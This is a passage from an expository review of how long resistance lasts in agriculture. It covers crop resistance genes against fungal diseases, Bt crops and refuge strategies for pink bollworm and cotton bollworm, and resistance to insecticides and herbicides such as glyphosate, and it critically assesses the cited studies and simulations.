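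The fungus adapts quickly because it reproduces sexually every year, forms very large populations, and carries its avirulence genes in parts of the genome that mutate fast. In some places, virulent strains were also already common. Virulence against *Rlm1* was extremely rare in France when the gene came into use, but 54% of 26 isolates collected in Australia and New Zealand between 1971 and 2002 were virulent against it. *LepR3* detects the same fungal protein as *Rlm1*, so a strain that had lost this protein could infect plants carrying either gene. This cross-resistance probably helps explain why the Australian variety failed in three years.

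*Rlm7* lasted much longer, even though French growers planted it heavily from 2004. Petit-Houdenot and Fudal report that 4% of French isolates were virulent against it in 2010 and 19% in 2013, when 50% to 70% of the crop carried the gene. These figures are easy to compare with the formula because the fungus has essentially one generation a year in Europe. If the gene gave complete resistance and virulence had no fitness cost, the formula gives a rise from 4% to between 25% and 61% in three years. A fitness cost of 11% would explain the slower spread if 50% of the crop carried the gene, and a cost of 47% would explain it if 70% did. But if *Rlm7* covered only about 44% of the crop on average over those years, the spread can be explained without any fitness cost.

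There are other reasons to suspect that escaping *Rlm7* harms the fungus. *Rlm7* detects a protein called AvrLm4-7, which seems to help the fungus infect plants. The protein also hides another one, AvrLm3, from the resistance gene *Rlm3*, so a strain that loses the gene for AvrLm4-7 escapes *Rlm7* but becomes detectable by *Rlm3*. Some strains have avoided this through small mutations that let them escape *Rlm7* and still hide AvrLm3. Breeders had also put *Rlm7* into varieties with good partial resistance, so the plants' other defences may have helped it last.

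*Rlm3* in Canada doesn't fit the usual cycle. Although many varieties carried it, it lost its effect over more than a decade instead of collapsing. Vasquez-Teuber and colleagues think the reasons for such differences are still mostly unknown, and they doubt that anyone can predict how long a gene will last without studying the matching avirulence gene.

### Rice blast

*Rapid evolution of avirulence genes in rice blast fungus Magnaporthe oryzae* notes that the fungus often overcomes a resistant rice variety within a few years of release. Valent attributes this to how quickly the fungus's avirulence genes mutate. Strains often lose these genes, which also turn up at new places on the chromosomes. Valent takes this as a sign that the fungus can lose an avirulence gene when growers plant varieties with the matching resistance gene, and regain it later.

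A long American record is consistent with this idea. *Avirulence genes of Magnaporthe oryzae are a pathogen defense arsenal* (Wang, Billings and colleagues, 2026) looked for eight avirulence genes in 840 isolates collected in the southern United States between 1959 and 2017, and compared the results with records of the rice varieties farmers planted. Farmers planted more and more rice with the resistance gene *Pi-ta* from the late 1980s to the late 1990s, but had almost stopped by the late 2000s. The share of isolates with the matching avirulence gene, *AVR-Pita1*, fell below half in the early 2000s and then recovered to 99%. Rice carrying *Pi-ta* resisted about 94% of the 64 recent isolates that Wang and colleagues tested on it.

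The recovery suggests that virulence against *Pi-ta* reduces the fungus's fitness where the gene is absent, although Wang and colleagues did not measure this directly. They had to fill long gaps in the planting records, including most of the 1980s in three states, and they chose the time lag between planting and response that gave the strongest statistical fit. Their estimate that the fungus responds after 5 to 10 years is therefore rough.

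The recovery doesn't mean that *Pi-ta* would last as long a second time. If 1% of the fungus is still virulent, half the rice carries the gene, and virulence doesn't reduce fitness, virulent strains would make up half the population in about seven generations. The blast fungus can go through that many in a season. Not every avirulence gene comes back, either. *AVR-Pia* and *AVR-Pii* stayed very rare for decades after American farmers had stopped planting rice with the matching resistance genes. Losing these avirulence genes may not have reduced the fungus's fitness, or too few copies may have remained for them to spread again.

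### Stem rust and the Ug99 race

The gene *Sr31* protected wheat against stem rust for more than 25 years. Breeders transferred it into wheat on a piece of rye chromosome, and varieties carrying it spread around the world from the 1970s. Then a race of the fungus that could infect these varieties appeared in Uganda. Pretorius and colleagues reported it in 2000, and it became known as Ug99, after the country and the year 1999. In 2006, scientists in Kenya found a variant that could also infect wheat with *Sr24*, another widely used resistance gene.

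The same piece of rye chromosome carries *Pm8*, a gene against powdery mildew. In the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh, the share of the mildew population virulent against *Pm8* rose from under 10% in the early 1990s to over 50% within a decade. The two genes came in the same plants, so the area planted cannot explain why *Sr31* lasted longer. Differences between the two fungi must explain much of the gap. Stem rust was also scarce in most wheat regions during those decades, so there were fewer spores in which a virulent mutant could arise.

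### Two decades of wheat mildew in the Himalayas

The figures for *Pm8* come from Mehta, Kaur and colleagues (2026), whose *Deciphering a pathogen's evolution* compares 215 mildew isolates from Himachal Pradesh from 1994–98 with 70 from 2015–19. They inoculated seedlings of nine wheat lines, each with a different known resistance gene, and ten days later scored the infection from 0 to 4, counting 3 or 4 as virulent. They grouped isolates with the same pattern of virulence into types, 66 in the first period and 25 in the second, and calculated the share of types that could infect each line.

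The shares in the table follow from the averages and slopes that Mehta and colleagues published.

| Gene | Virulent types, 1994–98 | Virulent types, 2015–19 | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pm1a* | 11% | 52% | broken |
| *Pm3c* | 58% | 92% | broken |
| *Pm5a* | 52% | 88% | broken |
| *Pm6* | 39% | 60% | broken |
| *Pm8* | 53% | 84% | broken |
| *Pm2* | 27% | 0% | durable |
| *Pm3a* | 48% | 36% | durable |
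| *Pm3b* | 45% | 4% | durable |
| *Pm4a* | 26% | 16% | durable |

The verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem. Mehta and colleagues classified each gene by the slope of its effectiveness over time, but they had only two periods, so the slope is just the difference between them. The change for *Pm6* was not statistically significant (p = 0.061), and the 69% they report in the text for the later period does not match their slope. They also counted types instead of isolates, which gives a rare type the same weight as a common one.

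In the 1990s, nearly half of the mildew types could infect plants with *Pm3b*, so "durable" is a strange label for it. The mildew seems to have since lost this ability, much as the American blast fungus regained *AVR-Pita1*. Fewer types could infect plants with *Pm2* to begin with, but its record also looks more like a recovery than twenty years of steady protection. Mehta and colleagues trace the failure of other genes to their use in popular varieties, which had acquired some of them by accident along with genes against rust. They give no comparable planting history for *Pm2*, *Pm3b* or *Pm4a*, so it is hard to tell whether these genes withstood heavy use or were little used.

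The average isolate could overcome 3.9 of the nine genes in the first period and 4.6 in the second, while the population became less diverse. Mehta and colleagues think a few highly virulent types had taken over.

### Genes that have held for decades

Some resistance genes have lasted despite heavy use. The wheat gene *Lr34* slows leaf rust, yellow rust and powdery mildew, mainly in adult plants. It had helped protect wheat for more than 50 years when Krattinger and colleagues identified its DNA sequence in 2009. Growers across Europe have planted barley carrying *mlo* since about 1980, and *mlo* still stops powdery mildew.

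The usual explanation for how long *Lr34* has lasted is that it protects only partially. Strains that it slows down still reproduce, so a strain that overcomes it gains only a modest advantage. Spreading the protection over many genes should reduce that advantage further. If one gene in every field cuts the fungus's reproduction by 30%, a mutant that completely overcomes it leaves about 1.4 times as many offspring as other strains. Starting at one in a million, the mutant makes up half the population after about 39 generations, or 5 years at eight generations a season. Five genes that each cut reproduction by 7% would protect the crop about as well, but a mutant that overcomes one of them leaves less than 8% more offspring and needs about 190 generations, or 24 years. On the same assumptions, a gene that gives complete protection on 90% of the land would fail within the first season.

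By this reckoning, a partial effect alone can't explain why *Lr34* has lasted 50 years. The fungus probably can't overcome it with a simple mutation. *Lr34* codes for a protein that moves substances across cell membranes, and nobody has found a fungal protein that it detects, so there may be no such protein for the fungus to lose.

*mlo* is a broken version of a barley gene whose protein the mildew fungus needs to enter the plant's cells. To overcome it, the fungus would have to gain a new way of getting in, which is much harder than losing a protein. *mlo* is a single gene that gives nearly complete resistance, so crop resistance can last without being partial or depending on many genes. But the first barley lines with *mlo* developed dead spots on their leaves and yielded less, and breeders needed years to reduce these effects.

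A gene should also last if it detects a protein that the pathogen can't do without, unless the protein can change and still work. The rice gene *Xa7* protects against bacterial blight, and Wang and colleagues describe field studies in which bacteria that had escaped it were less aggressive and failed to persist. A fungus that causes wilt in tomatoes needs its proteins Avr2 and Avr3 to infect at full strength, and Petit-Houdenot and Fudal report that it never deletes the genes for either. However, three different small mutations in Avr2 escape the tomato gene *I-2* without making the fungus any weaker. Petit-Houdenot and Fudal knew of no mutation in Avr3 that escapes the matching gene, *I-3*. Resistance lasts when few mutations would let the pathogen escape and still infect well, and the importance of the protein is only a rough guide to that.

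### Is partial resistance always durable?

Wheat breeders put much of their hope in adult-plant resistance, which is incomplete and develops as the plant matures. *Challenges to wheat disease resistance and current global strategies* (Singh, Hodson and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the main ways of limiting losses to rust. Its reputation for durability rests largely on cases such as *Lr34*, but not all adult-plant resistance has lasted. In 2014, Sørensen and colleagues reported that a form that had long been effective in wheat worked against only some races of yellow rust, which became clear when new races appeared in Europe.

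Vasquez-Teuber and colleagues describe an oilseed rape gene, *RlmSTEE98*, that only partly limits stem canker, yet works by detecting a single fungal protein in the stem. The fungus might overcome it with one mutation, just as it overcomes genes that protect completely. Partial resistance in the field therefore doesn't show that many genes are involved or that the resistance is hard to overcome. Partial resistance can also weaken without any change in the pathogen, for instance in a long heat wave.

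In *Durable resistance or efficient disease control?*, Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues (2023) simulated rust in a farming landscape and varied how strongly adult-plant resistance worked, how late it began, and which part of the fungus's life cycle it affected. Weak or late resistance put little selection pressure on the fungus and tended to last, but it did not protect the crop effectively. Stronger resistance could protect the crop in the short term, but the fungus could also overcome it quickly.

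This seems at odds with the earlier rust simulation, in which partial resistance wore away slowly and protected the crop better than a single strong gene. The two simulations used related models, so their disagreement can't settle what happens in real fields. But it does show that knowing resistance is partial isn't enough to predict how long it will last. In both simulations, the outcome depended on which part of the fungus's life cycle the resistance slowed, and in the later one it also depended on how strong the effect was and when it began.

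### How much land to plant

In *Differential impact of landscape‐scale strategies for crop cultivar deployment on disease dynamics*, Papaïx, Rimbaud and colleagues (2017) simulated 50 years of a rust-like fungus on a landscape of about 155 fields. Some fields had a susceptible variety, and the rest had one that combined complete and partial resistance. Across 5,400 runs, they varied the share of land under the resistant variety from 10% to 90%, whether its fields were clumped together or scattered, and the fungus's spread, spore production and fitness cost.

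In simulations by Papaïx and colleagues, a fungus evolved the ability to infect a resistant crop variety in 88.5% of runs. They dated the loss of resistance to the first year in which the variety's healthy leaf area dropped by 5%. The median durability was 5 years, but in almost 40% of runs the variety lost its immunity after one or two years. Of all the factors they varied, the share of land planted with the resistant variety mattered most.

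The best mix and layout of fields depended on the aim, so a breeder who wants a gene to last and a farmer worried about next year's harvest could reasonably prefer different ones. Crop resistance lasted longest when the resistant variety covered little land and its fields lay close together, because fewer spores then crossed from susceptible fields. But while the variety was still immune, the neighbouring susceptible crop stayed healthiest when resistant fields covered most of the land and were scattered through it. After the fungus had adapted, overall disease was lowest when resistant and susceptible crops covered roughly equal areas in scattered fields.

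Like the earlier rust simulation, this one is better for comparing strategies than for predicting lifespans. Papaïx and colleagues could change only the share of resistant crop in a landscape, which nobody can do with a real farming region. But the 88.5% is a share of the combinations they chose to run, and other mutation rates or fitness costs would have given a different number. The landscape also stayed the same for 50 years, whereas real growers change varieties when one begins to fail.

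Papaïx and colleagues discarded 7.2% of their simulation runs because the fungus died out early, which happened most often where resistant fields were numerous and scattered. The resistant variety would never have failed in those runs, so leaving them out understates how long resistance lasted in the model under heavy planting. Lo Iacono and colleagues found that heavy planting could be beneficial precisely because the fungus might die out by chance.

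There is little field evidence on how the share of a crop carrying a resistance gene affects how long the gene lasts, but some comes from American rice records. Wang and colleagues estimate from these records that about 80% of the blast fungus would carry *AVR-Pita1* where no rice carries *Pi-ta*, and under 10% would where half the rice does. This agrees with the simulation that a gene loses its effect sooner when it is planted more widely, at least for one gene in one country.

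## How long do insect-killing crops last, and do unprotected refuges help?

Insect-killing crops provide better field evidence on how much land to protect, because some governments have required farmers to leave part of their land unprotected. These crops, called Bt crops, carry a bacterial gene and make one or more insecticidal proteins in their tissues. Growers had sprayed Bt proteins for decades before Bt corn and Bt cotton came into use in 1996. By 2019, 77% of the world's cotton was Bt cotton, according to *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023).

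A crop that makes its own insecticide can kill pests that sprays rarely reach. Pink bollworm caterpillars, for example, feed on seeds inside the cotton boll, where Bt cotton also makes its insecticidal protein. Because every caterpillar that feeds on the crop eats this protein, the crop also selects strongly for resistance.

### How the proteins kill and how insects escape

The caterpillar has to swallow the protein. Enzymes in its gut cut the protein down to an active toxin, which binds to receptors on the cells lining the gut. The toxin molecules then cluster and form pores in the cell membranes. Charged particles and water flood in, and the cells swell and burst. The caterpillar dies from gut damage, starvation or blood poisoning. Fabrick and colleagues describe this as the widely accepted account. In a rival account, binding sets off a signal that kills the cell from within, but the evidence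 for that comes only from insect cells grown in culture.

Bt proteins don't harm people or most beneficial insects. But they depend on particular receptors, and one change in the receptor can be enough for resistance, because a toxin that can't bind can't form pores. Hawkins and colleagues saw the same drawback in modern pesticides. Pink bollworms resist Cry1Ac, the protein in the first Bt cotton, through mutations in a receptor called cadherin, and researchers have reported 20 mutant versions of its gene. Killing half the caterpillars in laboratory strains with this resistance took over 200 times the normal concentration.

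A second protein, Cry2Ab, binds to a different site than Cry1Ac. Fabrick and colleagues found that pink bollworms resistant to Cry1Ac had little or no cross-resistance to Cry2Ab. Resistance to Cry2Ab involves mutations in a different gene.

### The global record

In Tabashnik's record, a pest that becomes resistant to three proteins in two countries counts as six cases. *Surge in insect resistance to transgenic crops and prospects for sustainability* (2017) reports 3 cases of practical resistance in 2005 and 16 in 2016. The number reached 26 in 2020 and 30 in Tabashnik's update of August 2024. In September 2025, Tabashnik and Carrière counted at least 31 in *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids*. The latest figure, at least 35 cases in 11 species and eight countries, comes from Wang, Kerns and colleagues in *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between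 Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt* (April 2026).

The number of monitored cases has grown as well. Practical resistance accounted for 16 of 36 cases in 2016 (44%), 26 of 73 in 2020 (36%) and 30 of 80 in 2024 (38%), so the share of failures has not risen since 2016. However, newly added cases may have had less time to fail, so a stable share could hide a rising failure rate among older ones. Besides the 26 cases of practical resistance, the 73 cases in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) included 17 early warnings of resistance and 30 cases with no decrease in susceptibility.

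The 16 failures up to 2016 took just over five years on average, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *insects build resistance bt crops little five years study shows* (2017). The typical lifespan of a Bt crop must be longer, because this average leaves out the 17 cases with no loss at that time, some with crops that still worked after 20 years. A case counts as practical resistance even when only some of a country's pest populations are resistant, so the crop may still work elsewhere in the country.

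Pests have evolved practical resistance to Bt corn more often than to Bt cotton. Carrière and Tabashnik (2023), in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, counted it in 19 of 38 cases for corn and 6 of 31 for cotton.

Damage to a Bt crop doesn't prove the pest is resistant. *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops* (Yan, Jing and Wang, 2026) lists other explanations, including the wrong seed, uneven production of the toxin, and injury by a pest the crop was not meant to control.

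### How a refuge slows resistance

How much a refuge helps depends on whether an insect needs one copy of the resistance gene to be protected (dominant resistance) or two (recessive resistance).

Suppose one gene copy in a thousand is resistant, and a million caterpillars hatch from parents that mated at random. About 1 caterpillar has two resistant copies, 1,998 have one and 998,001 have none. Suppose also that 5% hatch in a refuge of ordinary plants, where they all survive, and the rest hatch on a Bt crop that kills every susceptible caterpillar.

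If resistance is recessive, caterpillars with fewer than two resistant gene copies die on the Bt crop. The survivors are about 50,000 caterpillars from the refuge, 100 of which have one resistant copy, and the single caterpillar with two. About 102 of their 100,002 gene copies are resistant, so the frequency rises by about 2%, from 0.001 to 0.00102. If resistance is fully dominant, all 1,999 caterpillars with at least one resistant copy survive wherever they hatch. Of the survivors' roughly 103,800 gene copies, 2,000 are then resistant, and the frequency rises about 19-fold in one generation.

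| Refuge | Type of resistance | Frequency after one generation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Recessive | 0.00102 | up about 2% |
| 5% | Dominant | 0.0193 | about 19-fold |
| 20% | Recessive | 0.001004 | up about 0.4% |
| 20% | Dominant | 0.0050 | about 5-fold |

The refuge works because the rare moth with two copies of the resistance gene almost always mates with a susceptible moth from the refuge. Their offspring inherit only one copy, and if resistance is recessive, the Bt crop kills them. Without a refuge, only fully resistant insects would survive, and all their offspring would be resistant too. When resistance is dominant, the refuge still dilutes the resistant survivors, but the crop doesn't kill their offspring.

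Because dominance can depend on the dose, plant developers aim for a toxin concentration that kills nearly all caterpillars with one resistant copy. The high-dose/refuge strategy combines such a dose with a refuge. Entomologists measure dominance with a number, h, from 0 (recessive) to 1 (dominant). Fabrick and colleagues report an h of 0 in 17 tests on nine laboratory strains of pink bollworm.

The refuge also has to be close enough to the Bt crop for moths from the two to meet. In Arizona, refuges within 0.75 kilometres of Bt cotton had the greatest potential to delay resistance in pink bollworm, according to *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries*.

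### Fitness costs and incomplete resistance

Resistant insects may do worse on the Bt crop than on the same crop without Bt. Entomologists call this incomplete resistance, and it is separate from any fitness cost the insects have on ordinary plants. Carrière and Tabashnik measured it by dividing a resistant strain's survival on the Bt crop by its survival on the ordinary version. A value of 1 means resistance is complete.

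Carrière and Tabashnik compared countries where a pest had evolved practical resistance with countries where it had not. In 24 studies of incomplete resistance, the average value was 0.76 with practical resistance and 0.43 without it. The evidence on fitness costs was weaker. In 66 studies, the average cost was 14% with practical resistance and 21% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suspected that inbreeding or other differences between laboratory strains had hidden the costs in the sugarcane borer. When they left that species out, the averages were 14% and 30%, but the difference still fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

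Carrière and Tabashnik then simulated how many generations the resistance allele would take to rise from a frequency of 0.001 to above 0.5. For partly dominant resistance, they used a dominance value (h) of 0.26, which was measured in the corn earworm.

| Refuge | Recessive, complete, no cost | Recessive, survival ratio 0.43, cost 30% | Partly dominant, complete, no cost | Partly dominant, survival ratio 0.76, cost 14% |
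|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 162 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 129 | 321 | 7 | 8 |
| 20% | 270 | over 400 | 10 | 12 |

Dominance had by far the largest effect. With a 10% refuge, fully recessive resistance took 18 times as long to spread as partly dominant resistance. Incomplete resistance had the second-largest effect. Recessive resistance spreads only through insects that have two copies of the resistance gene and survive on the Bt crop. If fewer than half of the insects with two copies survive, resistance takes more than twice as long to spread as it would if they all survived.

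The fitness cost made little difference in most runs. With recessive resistance and a 5% refuge, raising the cost from 14% to 30% added less than 2% to the time to resistance. The simulated cost affected only insects with two copies of the resistance allele, and when the allele's frequency is 0.001, just one insect in a million has two. The cost can matter much more once resistance is common.

These traits tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them delays resistance in the field. Carrière and Tabashnik suggest that the traits have a common cause. A pest that already tolerates Bt fairly well may need only a small genetic change to survive on the crop, and such a change may do the pest little harm and protect it even if it inherits only one copy.

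### Early predictions

Tabashnik recalls that in 1997, shortly after the first Bt crops went on sale, entomologists used models to predict that pests could become resistant in as few as three years. By 2005, after nine years of use, there were three cases of practical resistance, and in many combinations of pest and protein, the protein has now stayed effective for more than twenty years. Three years was the lower limit of the prediction, though, and models of this kind can produce very different lifespans. Pink bollworm has five generations a year in Arizona, so the 5, 70 and 270 generations in the table would take 1, 14 and 54 years.

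Counting from a crop's launch also makes it seem more durable, because farmers usually take years to adopt it widely. In China's Yangtze River Valley, researchers first detected resistance in pink bollworm eight years after Bt cotton arrived, but only two years after Bt varieties passed 80% of the cotton area (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2012, *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China*). Measured from the start of heavy use, the first sign of resistance came about as fast as the modellers had feared, although the crop was still far from failing to control the pest.

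### Pink bollworm in three countries

Entomologists have good records of pink bollworm on Bt cotton in India, China and the United States, the three largest cotton producers, and the outcomes differed greatly.

| Country | Refuges of ordinary cotton | Did Bt cotton kill nearly all susceptible caterpillars? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Scarce, despite a 20% requirement | No | Practical resistance to two proteins |
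| China (Yangtze River Valley) | 6% of cotton in 2009 and 2010, more later through mixed seed | No | Resistance rose, then fell |
| United States (Arizona) | Over 25% of cotton each year, 1996–2005 | Yes | No resistance, then eradication |

India approved cotton with Cry1Ac in 2002, after several years of reported illegal planting. The government required refuges of at least 20%, but farmers largely did not plant them. Researchers found the first resistant population in a sample collected in Gujarat in 2008. Cotton with both Cry1Ac and Cry2Ab went on sale in 2006, and by 2015, less than ten years later, researchers had documented widespread practical resistance to it. For a genetic study of Cry2Ab resistance, *ABC transporter mis-splicing associated with resistance to Bt toxin Cry2Ab*, researchers collected 11 large caterpillars that winter from bolls in seven districts, and tests confirmed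 that every boll contained both toxins.

In the Yangtze River Valley, Bt varieties rose from 9% of cotton in 2000 to 94% in 2009, with no refuge requirement. Wan and colleagues tested caterpillars from 51 field samples at a diagnostic dose. None of the 24 samples from 2005–2007 had survivors, but 15 of the 27 from 2008–2010 did. Median survival in the later samples was only 1.6%, and nobody had reported the cotton failing.

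Then farmers began buying a cheaper kind of seed. Seed companies cross Bt cotton with ordinary cotton to make hybrids, which requires expensive hand pollination. Letting the hybrids pollinate themselves produces much cheaper seed, but about a quarter of it inherits no Bt gene and grows into ordinary plants scattered among the Bt plants. Farmers chose this seed for its price and yield, apparently without knowing that they were planting a refuge, according to *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm* (2019). Resistance fell between 2011 and 2015, and pink bollworm was still susceptible in 2017. In simulations that Fabrick and colleagues cite, the mixed seed, together with incomplete resistance and the lower fitness of resistant insects on ordinary plants, was enough to explain the decline.

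After a decade of Bt cotton in Arizona, Tabashnik and colleagues screened the DNA of more than 5,500 pink bollworms from the field and found that resistance was still rare, they reported in *Abstracts of the Fifth International Symposium on Molecular Insect Science*. The risk of resistance had seemed high because pink bollworm lives mainly on cotton there, more than half the cotton was Bt from 1997, and researchers had already bred resistant strains in the laboratory. Most growers had planted the refuges that the government required.

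From 2006, the Environmental Protection Agency let Arizona's farmers stop planting refuges as part of a campaign to eradicate pink bollworm. California growers had relied on sterile moths since 1968 to keep the pest out of the San Joaquin Valley.

The new step was to release sterile moths over fields of Bt cotton. A resistant moth that mates with a sterile one leaves no offspring, so sterile moths can replace a refuge without adding the pests that a refuge produces.

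The Arizona releases totaled 11.4 billion moths between 2006 and 2014, according to Tabashnik. Fields of ordinary cotton received ten times as many moths per hectare as Bt fields. From 2010 to 2018, inspectors found no pink bollworm caterpillars in 86,413 bolls of ordinary cotton. In 2018, the US Department of Agriculture declared the pest eradicated from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States. Because the pest was eradicated, nobody knows how much longer refuges alone would have delayed resistance there.

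The comparison can't isolate the effect of refuges because the dose differed too. Bt cotton killed nearly every susceptible pink bollworm in Arizona, but 1% to 11% of susceptible caterpillars survived on it in the Yangtze River Valley in October 2001 and 2002. Wan and colleagues also report substantial survival in India. Arizona therefore had both the larger refuges and the stronger dose. The countries also differed in climate, farm size and the number of toxins in use.

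Genetic differences might also explain the outcomes. Pink bollworm may be native to the region around India and have reached China and the United States later, perhaps with less genetic variation. Fabrick and colleagues think management is a better explanation, because resistance involves the same two genes in all three countries. Moths in the United States and China could therefore become resistant, but the mutations may still have been more common in India at the start.

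Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. In 2010 and 2011, 65% of pink bollworms from Anand in Gujarat, where farmers had adopted Bt cotton quickly, were resistant to Cry1Ac. None were resistant in a sample from Akola in Maharashtra, where adoption had been much slower, according to *Alternative Splicing and Highly Variable Cadherin Transcripts Associated with Field-Evolved Resistance*. India's cotton bollworm, which feeds on many plants besides cotton, had not evolved practical resistance. The Chinese reversal is probably the best evidence from pink bollworm, because resistance fell in the same region after the refuge grew. However, Tabashnik co-authored most of this research, so the studies are not fully independent.

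### A refuge against dominant resistance

The cotton bollworm in northern China was a harder test. In *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*, Guan, Dai and colleagues (2023) tracked a mutation that gives largely dominant resistance to Cry1Ac (h = 0.79). They screened the DNA of 10,954 moths from six provinces and tested 129,408 caterpillars at a diagnostic dose. The mutation's frequency rose from 0.001 in 2006 to 0.10 in 2016 and was still 0.10 in 2020, although a rapid takeover had seemed likely. The share of resistant caterpillars rose from 0.93% in 2010 to 7.6% in 2016, and the further rise to 9.3% in 2020 was not statistically significant.

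Over the same period, farmers moved away from cotton because labour was expensive and prices were low. The cotton area in these provinces fell by 78% between 2010 and 2019, while farmers planted more non-Bt corn, which the bollworm also eats. Guan and colleagues estimated that the refuge averaged 66% in 2007–2015 and 85% in 2016–2019, based on the area of each ordinary host plant and how many bollworms it produces. They also cite an earlier study that used the carbon in the bodies of moths caught in Bt cotton fields to show that 40% to 57% had grown up on corn or similar plants.

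Guan and colleagues simulated the mutation's spread. Its frequency passed 0.75 by 2007 with no refuge, and by 2009 with only ordinary cotton as a refuge. When they included the other host plants, the simulated frequency in 2020 was 0.13, close to the observed 0.10. They also checked whether changes in spraying could explain why the mutation stopped spreading. Farmers had sprayed other crops more, which would have killed more susceptible moths, and cotton less, which would have let more resistant ones survive, so both changes should have helped the mutation spread.

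The larger refuge could not have stopped the mutation by itself. In the worked example, an 85% refuge would still let fully dominant resistance grow by about 18% per generation, compared with 51% for a 66% refuge. The simulation also included incomplete resistance and a 36% loss of fitness in insects with two copies of the mutation. When the mutation's frequency is 0.10, one insect in a hundred has two copies, compared with one in a million at 0.001, so the fitness loss affected far more insects as the mutation spread. Guan and colleagues suggest that selection for resistance on Bt cotton and selection against it on other plants may have balanced each other.

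Four years is a short time to establish such a balance, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest rise in resistance. About a fifth of the resistant insects did not carry the mutation, so other forms of resistance may be spreading. The large refuge also made moths more abundant, and farmers lost more yield and sprayed more on crops other than cotton.

Regulators are unlikely to ask cotton growers to leave 85% of their land unprotected. A refuge that large is realistic only for a pest that eats several crops, while most of those crops are not Bt. In the United States, where more than three-quarters of both corn and cotton were Bt between 2009 and 2020, many populations of the corn earworm, a close relative of the bollworm, have become resistant to the Cry proteins. Guan and colleagues warn that widespread planting of Bt corn in northern China could shrink the bollworm's refuge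 and speed up its resistance to both Bt corn and Bt cotton.

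## How long have sprayed pesticides and treated bed nets lasted?

Farmers can change the timing, dose and choice of a spray, which they can't do with the toxin in a Bt crop. Even so, resistance to some sprayed products appeared within two years. The table shows how long each product or group had been in use when scientists first confirmed resistance.

| Product or group | First resistant target | Years after introduction |
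|---|---|---|
| DDT (insecticide) | House fly, Sweden, 1946 | under 5 |
| Pyrethroids on cotton (insecticides) | Cotton bollworm, Australia, 1983 | about 6 |
| Diamides (insecticides) | Diamondback moth | within 2 |
| 2,4-D (herbicide) | Wild carrot and spreading dayflower, 1957 | about 11 |
| Chlorsulfuron (herbicide) | Prickly lettuce, United States, 1987 | about 5 |
| Glyphosate (herbicide) | Rigid ryegrass, Australia, 1996 | 22 |
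| Phenylamides (fungicides) | Potato blight and related organisms | 2 |
| Benzimidazoles (fungicides) | Various fungi | 2 |

The fungicide figures come from an industry body, the Fungicide Resistance Action Committee, by way of the textbook chapter *Fungicide Resistance*.

The first case of resistance anywhere is a poor guide to when resistance will appear in other countries. British scientists first confirmed glyphosate resistance in the UK in early 2025, half a century after the product went on sale. They found it in three populations of Italian rye-grass, according to AHDB's *More potential cases of glyphosate resistance in Italian rye-grass* (2025).

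### Insecticides

The Arthropod Pesticide Resistance Database, which covers insects, mites and their relatives, has recorded resistance in 632 species, up from 543 in 2002. It counts a species after one documented case, even if many populations of that species are still susceptible.

DDT and pyrethroids both kill by holding open the sodium channels that nerve cells use to send signals. Many resistant insects have a mutation in these channels, called *kdr* (for "knockdown resistance"), that protects them from both. Years of DDT spraying therefore selected for a mutation that also made the later pyrethroids less effective.

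Other insects break the poison down faster. In some fruit flies, a mobile piece of DNA has landed next to the gene for a detoxifying enzyme, and the flies make more of the enzyme as a result. Hawkins and colleagues report that this protects them against DDT and several other classes of insecticide. Some insects had a suitable enzyme before the insecticide existed. Aphids that live on tobacco make large amounts of an enzyme that breaks down nicotine, and also resist neonicotinoids, synthetic relatives of nicotine.

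Insects can also avoid the poison. Manufacturers used glucose to make cockroach baits attractive, and in 1993 Silverman and Bieman reported that some German cockroaches had inherited an aversion to glucose. The insecticide would still have killed these cockroaches if they had eaten it, so a laboratory test that applied it directly to their bodies would not have revealed the aversion.

Products often stay on sale long after resistance appears. In July 2026, a standard dose of the pyrethroid cypermethrin killed only 34% of corn earworm moths in 312 tests, according to Virginia Tech's *Corn earworm cypermethrin adult vial test update* (2026). Growers spray to kill the caterpillars, so the test doesn't measure control in the field, but Virginia Tech still advised them to consider other insecticides.

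### Herbicides

The *International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database* (Heap, 2026) listed 275 resistant weed species and 548 cases in June 2026. A case is one species resistant to one site of action, which is the enzyme or process that a herbicide disrupts. *Global perspective of herbicide-resistant weeds* (2014) reported 220 species and 404 cases, so weed scientists have added about 12 cases a year since then. Weeds have evolved resistance at 21 of the 31 known sites of action.

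Weeds evolve resistance to some kinds of herbicide far more often than to others. Chlorsulfuron and its relatives block ALS, an enzyme plants need to make certain amino acids, and 176 weed species now resist at least one ALS herbicide. Many different changes to the enzyme can protect a weed from these herbicides.

### Why experts trusted glyphosate

Glyphosate blocks a different enzyme, EPSPS, which plants need to make three other amino acids. Monsanto began selling it in 1974. Because it kills crops as well as weeds, farmers at first used it mainly before sowing, in orchards, and on land without crops.

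After two decades of glyphosate use without a confirmed case of resistance, some scientists thought resistance would stay extremely rare. Bradshaw, Padgette and colleagues (1997), who all worked for Monsanto, explained why in *Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance*. Changes that kept glyphosate out of its target enzyme, EPSPS, also tended to make the enzyme work less well, so a resistant weed might not survive. Even intense selection in the laboratory, sometimes with chemicals that cause mutations, had produced few resistant plants. Glyphosate also has no lasting effect in soil, so weeds that come up after spraying are under no selection for resistance.

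Alcántara-de la Cruz, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty years of glyphosate-resistant crops and weeds*, describe two other pieces of evidence from the time. In a laboratory experiment on thale cress, a small relative of cabbage, mutants resistant to two ALS herbicides appeared at a rate of 3.2 per 100,000, but no glyphosate-resistant mutants did. Scientists had also estimated that only about 5 in 100 million copies of the EPSPS gene were resistant.

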